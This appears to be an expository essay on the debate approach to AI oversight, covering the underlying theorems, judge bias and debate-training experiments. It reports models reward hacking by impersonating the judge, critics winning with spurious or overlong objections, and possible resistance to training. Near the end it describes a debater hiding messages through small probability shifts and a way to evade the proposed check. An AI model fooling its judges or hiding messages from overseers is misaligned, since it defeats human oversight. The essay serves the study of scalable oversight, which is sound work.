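People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a realistic protocol has to allow for randomness. The 2018 protocol for simulations could not, because a dishonest Alice could choose the random outcomes to suit herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by having the debaters generate the randomness together. Each step goes as follows.

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, for example the probability that a person would answer yes.
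2. Each debater names a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then collects many human answers to the question and rejects Alice's claim if her figure is too far off.

If Alice states 0.75 and the debaters name 0.62 and 0.81, their numbers add up to 1.43. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the bit is 1. As long as one debater chooses at random, the result is random, whatever the other does. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, the 0.75 might be the chance that a rater finds a clear flaw in a study.

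Alice could still shift every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and over many steps these shifts could change the outcome. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be $K$-Lipschitz. This means that if no answer's probability changes by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final output changes by less than $K\delta$. The judge has to collect

$$r = 192\,d^2\ln 100, \qquad d = \lceil 150K\rceil$$

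answers to the disputed question. For $K = 1$, $d$ is 150 and $r$ is about 19.9 million. This number is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with $T$. Part of it comes from a loose inequality in the proof, and Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, would reduce it to about 3.3 million with the same tolerances. One debate is guaranteed to give the right verdict only with probability 3/5, so the judge would also need to repeat the debate and take the majority.

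Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean version takes its random numbers from an outside source and uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust over those in the paper.

A larger $K$ is much worse, because $r$ grows with $K^2$. Suppose a contract passes only if readers approve all 1,000 of its passages, and each approval is certain. Lowering each approval's probability by 0.001% lowers the contract's chance of passing by about 1%, so $K$ is about 1,000 and the judge would need 20 trillion answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use contracts to motivate their work, but the protocol for random answers would be useless for this one. The simpler protocol works if readers always agree.

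Doubly-efficient debate covers polynomial-time computations that consult human judgement, as well as problems in NP and MA if Alice can find the proof. It does not cover problems in PSPACE that lack a polynomial-length argument people can check, which probably include perfect play in Go on large boards. For the problems it does cover, the advantage over judging a single answer is that a person checks one step instead of $T$, or samples answers for one step if the answers are random.

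### When the full argument is too long to write

A polynomial-length argument may still be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the paper on doubly-efficient debate, takes up this problem. It first considers the objection that some of a machine's reasoning might not break down into human-checkable steps at all. The reply relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Since human judgement and machine reasoning are both computations, a human-checkable version of the machine's reasoning should be at most polynomially longer.

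This reply has two weaknesses. If the slowdown is cubic, 10,000 machine steps become a trillion human-checkable ones. Checking a neural network's arithmetic would also show only that the network produced a certain answer, not that the answer was right.

The follow-up models machine intuition as a second oracle, which can answer yes, no or "I don't know". It can settle every question the human oracle can, and more, and each of its answers has a longer justification that people can check. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each an intuition that takes 1,000 human-checkable steps to justify. Justifying all of them would take a million steps. In a two-stage debate, Alice would write the 1,000 intuitive steps, Bob would dispute one, and Alice would write out the justification for only that step, so she would write 2,000 steps in total.

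This shortcut fails if Alice obfuscates. She can claim intuitive answers to 1,000 questions when the oracle's true response to all of them is "I don't know". If one answer is wrong, Bob can't tell which, so he must still check the full million steps.

The follow-up proposes that Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of that kind. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor. Because he already knows the factors, he can expose a false answer. For this to work, Bob must be able to make questions whose answers he knows, and Alice must not be able to tell them from the real ones.

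Sometimes he can do this easily. If the task is to find an input that produces a given output of a cryptographic hash function, Bob can pick the input first and compute the output. But in the proof-of-work puzzles used by cryptocurrencies, the output has to meet a fixed condition, and making a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. A commenter on the post also pointed out that the fresh copy could just say "I don't know". The researchers replied that they had no way to formalise when two questions are similar enough for this to count against Alice, but they had found a better protocol.

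### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, then has to show where his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
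2. Alice bets on whether Bob's estimate for the claim is too high or too low, and splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. A random draw from these new probabilities settles Alice's bet.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 on it, for $d$ rounds in all.
5. At the end, Alice bets against Bob's last estimate, and human judgement settles the bet.

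Suppose one of a plan's ten parts is unsound, neither debater knows which, and Alice claims that all ten are sound. Bob can say that exactly one part is unsound and give each part a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks a part and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the part is sound, so her average gain is $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$. If all ten parts are sound and Alice knows it, the same bet gains her $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so Bob loses by falsely claiming that there is a flaw.

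The method needs arguments that small errors don't overturn. A split is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. The ten-part plan has $\rho = 10$, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to a 10% risk. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable ones to remove the majority, so $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are.

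The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and co-wrote the corrected version of July 2026, which uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. The theorem now provides two guarantees.

- **Completeness:** if Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and the splits are $\rho$-stable, she can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does.
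- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average earnings to $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error $\eta$.

An unstable argument may lose even when it is correct, but soundness doesn't require stability, so Bob can still stop a false argument from succeeding. The stakes rise by a factor of $\rho$ each round so that Bob can't gain from an early lie that Alice exposes later.

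These guarantees are weakest for arguments in which every step matters. Halving a transcript of $T$ steps gives $\rho = 2$ and $d = \log_2 T$, so honest Alice is guaranteed to earn only $1/(2T)$. Training would then need roughly in proportion to $T$ debates to get a useful signal, no fewer than if Bob challenged steps at random. It needs fewer debates than random challenges would when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$, which can happen when many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion.

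Bob's strategy also requires a lot of computation. It uses on the order of $q\,2^{3q}nd^2/\eta^2$ operations, where $n$ is the length of the question, and each operation may run Alice's strategy once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as comparable to Alice's effort, but they treat $q$ as a small constant. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 64 with two subclaims per split and about a billion with ten. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure it uses to construct him needs the true answers and so would take exponential time. The proof does not show whether training could find him.

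Prover-estimator debate gives up more of PSPACE than doubly-efficient debate in one respect. Its theorem covers only problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time with human help. Even for these problems, the debate reliably rewards only stable arguments whose subclaims Alice can answer. In return, the debaters don't have to write out the whole argument.

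Stable arguments may be uncommon. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems written for the 2025 version, warns that most practical computations have at least one unstable step. For example, if Alice starts by misinterpreting the question, all the evidence she gathers may be irrelevant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, where one error can ruin the argument, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

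## The objection that real training and real judges do not fit the model

Even debaters capable of optimal play would have to win over a particular judge. The theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE has some polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. It does not guarantee this for a judge chosen beforehand, such as a person whose habits of judgement are already formed. A judge who always favours the longer speech also runs in polynomial time, but debaters playing optimally before that judge would compete on length.

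### The worries of 2018

Irving and colleagues raised this problem themselves. People are prone to belief bias, meaning they judge an argument by what they already believe rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's rebuttal may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

The judge may also lack the necessary concepts. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says the first mistake is on page 1729. The debaters might narrow the dispute to an inference that the judge can check without knowing what the words mean. For example, if a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both left adjoints and forgetful functors are unique, then the free functor is unique. They expect readers to feel uneasy about judging this way, and they are less sure how debate would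 handle concepts that people can't reduce to mechanical rules.

"AI safety via debate" also acknowledges that it has no theory showing that self-play reliably converges to optimal play. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then, with no lies to expose, forget how to expose them. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of past opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. The paper also could not show that near-optimal play would be honest.

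"AI safety via debate" answers the objection about judges by saying that the PSPACE argument implies a threshold of judging skill, above which only the debaters' capacity limits debate in practice. If people fall below it, the paper suggests taking majority votes, giving better judges more weight, teaching people to judge, or setting aside the questions that people judge badly.

The theorem shows that an error-free judge is above the threshold, but not how many errors a judge can make and stay above it. Average accuracy may be the wrong measure. In the prime-counting debate, one mistake in the final check is enough to make the judge accept a wrong count. If Alice knows of a single number below $2^{100}$ that the judge wrongly takes for a prime, she can claim one prime too many and, at each split, put the extra one in the half that contains this number. The judge will then accept the wrong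 count every time, despite being wrong about only one number in $10^{30}$.

### The digit experiment

The 2018 paper includes one experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen bright pixels, then froze it and used it as the judge. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

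The debaters were not trained but chose each move with a tree search that ran 10,000 simulated continuations, as a stand-in for optimal play. In the main version, the liar had to commit to a digit at the start, and the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies. In a version that was harder for the honest player, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
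|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate therefore helped a weak judge a great deal, especially when the liar couldn't change its claim. But the experimenters decided in advance which player would be honest, so the result shows that honesty was usually the better strategy without showing that a system in training would discover it. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel, though they could lie about a fact in an ordinary argument.

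The liar's search repeatedly exploited a weakness in the game. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread over many digits, but successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

### Human judges

Recent experiments have measured belief bias directly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in three short turns each.

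Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). So debate can move people away from false beliefs. But the judges had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway judges. Each of 369 people read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. This shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it accused the real culprit.

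The experiment probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't expose the manipulations. The result shows that the judges had exploitable biases, but not how well a trained opponent could counter them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but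 the result suggests that the threshold for AI judges depends on the critic as well as the judge.

### Training language models to debate

In all these experiments, the debaters followed prompts or ran a search. Training is a harder test because it gives debaters thousands of chances to discover what the judge gets wrong. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early positive result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions and assigned the sides, so a debater had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

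The strongest evidence so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct, voting eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

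Kenton and colleagues compared this with training Alice alone before the same judge, and with rewarding her from an answer key.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak was only two points, but the difference later in training matters more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or Bob. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak, which is useful on tasks without an answer key, where nobody would know when to stop training.

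Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared. They matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training. Both improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear cycling. A slow cycle might not show up in comparisons between nearby stages, but the result is encouraging.

In preliminary runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain them. They had also told Bob to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, since his reward depended on Alice losing. In a concurrent experiment that they discuss, the solver's accuracy also rose while the critic learned to win with spurious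 objections.

This is good evidence that debate can improve training with a fallible judge, but it hardly tests the theorem. A solution followed by one critique is a two-move debate, and debate reaches PSPACE only if the number of moves can grow with the size of the problem. Kenton and colleagues found that a third move, Alice's rebuttal, helped only when they weakened the judge. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals with prompted models. Neither experiment had debaters narrow a long argument to one checkable step.

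The judge in the DeepMind experiment also had to decide whether the final answer was right, even if Bob had found a flaw in the reasoning. A flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so the judge might have had to solve the problem again. In the theorem's debates, the judge checks only the disputed step.

In a separate run, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob whenever the judge reached the correct verdict, using the answer key only to set his reward. Bob learned slowly. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the harder part seems to be convincing the judge of the truth.

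### Learning from an unknown judge

Lechner and colleagues study this difficulty mathematically. In their model, the debaters know what kinds of judge they might face but not which one they have. In each round, Alice sees a question, predicts its answer and debates it with Bob. They then receive the judge's verdict but never learn the true answer. Lechner and colleagues measure success by how often Alice's prediction is wrong.

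They first prove a result in favour of competition. A debater's regret is the number of rounds it lost but could have won if it had known the judge. The number of wrong predictions is at most Alice's regret plus Bob's, so if both debaters learn to play well, few predictions will be wrong.

However, they also give an example in which competing debaters fail and cooperating ones succeed. There is one special question whose answer is unknown, and there are infinitely many numbered questions whose answer is always no. On the special question, the judge announces the right answer whatever the debaters say. On a numbered question, Alice must choose between two arguments, only one of which can withstand Bob's reply, and she can't tell which.

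Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they learn the answer to the special question from the first verdict on it. A competing Alice who wants to minimise her worst-case regret has to accept losing half of the numbered rounds. Random guessing on the special question also loses half the time, so it is no worse by this standard. If the special question comes up 1,000 times, she may keep guessing and make about 500 mistakes.

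But an Alice who remembered the first verdict would meet the same standard and make at most one mistake. The example therefore shows only that minimising worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning, and competing debaters may still be able to learn.

The result about faulty verdicts is more worrying. Let $d$ be the smallest upper limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee, without randomising, when the judge is reliable. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every $d$ there is a set of possible judges for which $k$ faulty verdicts can force on the order of $dk$ mistakes.

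Their proof uses a single yes-or-no question and $4d$ possible arguments. If the answer is yes, exactly one argument convinces the judge, and if it is no, none does. The debaters can try two arguments per round. An adversary reverses the verdict the first $k$ times the debaters find the convincing argument, so they may have to try every argument more than $k$ times. With $d = 10$ and $k = 20$, the debaters are expected to make about 200 mistakes in 800 rounds, an error rate of about 25%, even though the judge errs in at most 2.5% of rounds.

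In ordinary online learning, a learner that sees occasionally wrong answers can eventually reduce its error rate to about the rate of wrong answers. Debaters may never manage this, because they learn from a verdict only how the judge reacted to one set of arguments. Competition can't remove this limit, since cooperating debaters could imitate anything that competing ones do.

This is a worst case with specially constructed judges, and it requires the errors to fall on the one argument that matters. Random errors would rarely do that. A judge with a strong prior belief might reject the decisive argument whenever it came up, but many real questions have more than one convincing argument. Lechner and colleagues also prove that cooperating debaters can always keep their expected mistakes to at most $16kd$ when $d$ is finite, so a limited number of errors does only limited damage. They have no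 such guarantee for competing debaters.

### Juries and assumptions about training

One reply to judge error is to use several judges, as Irving suggested in 2025. This works well if the judges' errors are independent and each judge is usually right. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, so using several judges makes a shared bias worse.

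Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury. Weighted voting among people worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI juries, even with more judges. When similar AI judges discussed a case, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. The reverse was true of more varied juries, which suggests that a jury's diversity matters more than its size.

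Another reply is to state what training has to achieve as separate assumptions. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. According to Elasky and colleagues, this one needs debate to supply a trustworthy reward, and it adds assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

Convergence means training has to bring the debaters close enough to optimal play. The levelling-off at DeepMind is weak evidence of convergence, because debaters can stop improving long before they play well. Exploration means the model has to try the behaviour that training is supposed to reward. Kenton and colleagues tested something related by telling Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy reached about its usual peak. They call this a mild test, since a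 model that had learned to pursue its own aims might resist training in ways that a prompted model doesn't.

These assumptions make the argument's requirements explicit, but much of the argument then depends on them rather than on the theorem. If training stops far from optimal play, it makes little difference that optimal play could decide every problem in PSPACE.

### Correct verdicts can leave debaters free

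Even if the judge is reliable and training works, a debater may have several ways to win and can choose among them for reasons of its own. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, can prove that it is unsafe while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which the judge was not asked about.

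They analyse this in doubly-efficient debate with random steps, where Alice states a probability at each step and Bob can challenge it. Honest estimates vary a little, so Bob has to tolerate small differences. Alice can use this tolerance to send a hidden message, for example by raising every probability slightly to mean "yes" or lowering them all slightly to mean "no".

If she keeps each shift below $1/(16d)$, where $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$ as before, her chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. For $K = 1$, this allows shifts of up to about 0.0004. A single shift of size $\Delta$ reveals almost nothing, but over $T$ steps the information revealed grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$ until it approaches the whole message. With the largest shift allowed, $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. So the channel carries little information in short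 debates but a significant amount in very long ones.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last $W$ steps as well as individual errors. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average while a steady shift remains, so this check can detect shifts of about $1/(d\sqrt{W})$. With $W = 10{,}000$ and $K = 1$, that is one part in 15,000, about six times smaller than the shift Alice could otherwise use. However, the judge has to check all $W$ steps instead of one. Alice could also evade the check by alternating upward and downward shifts in a pattern that the intended reader knows, because the average error would then stay close to zero.
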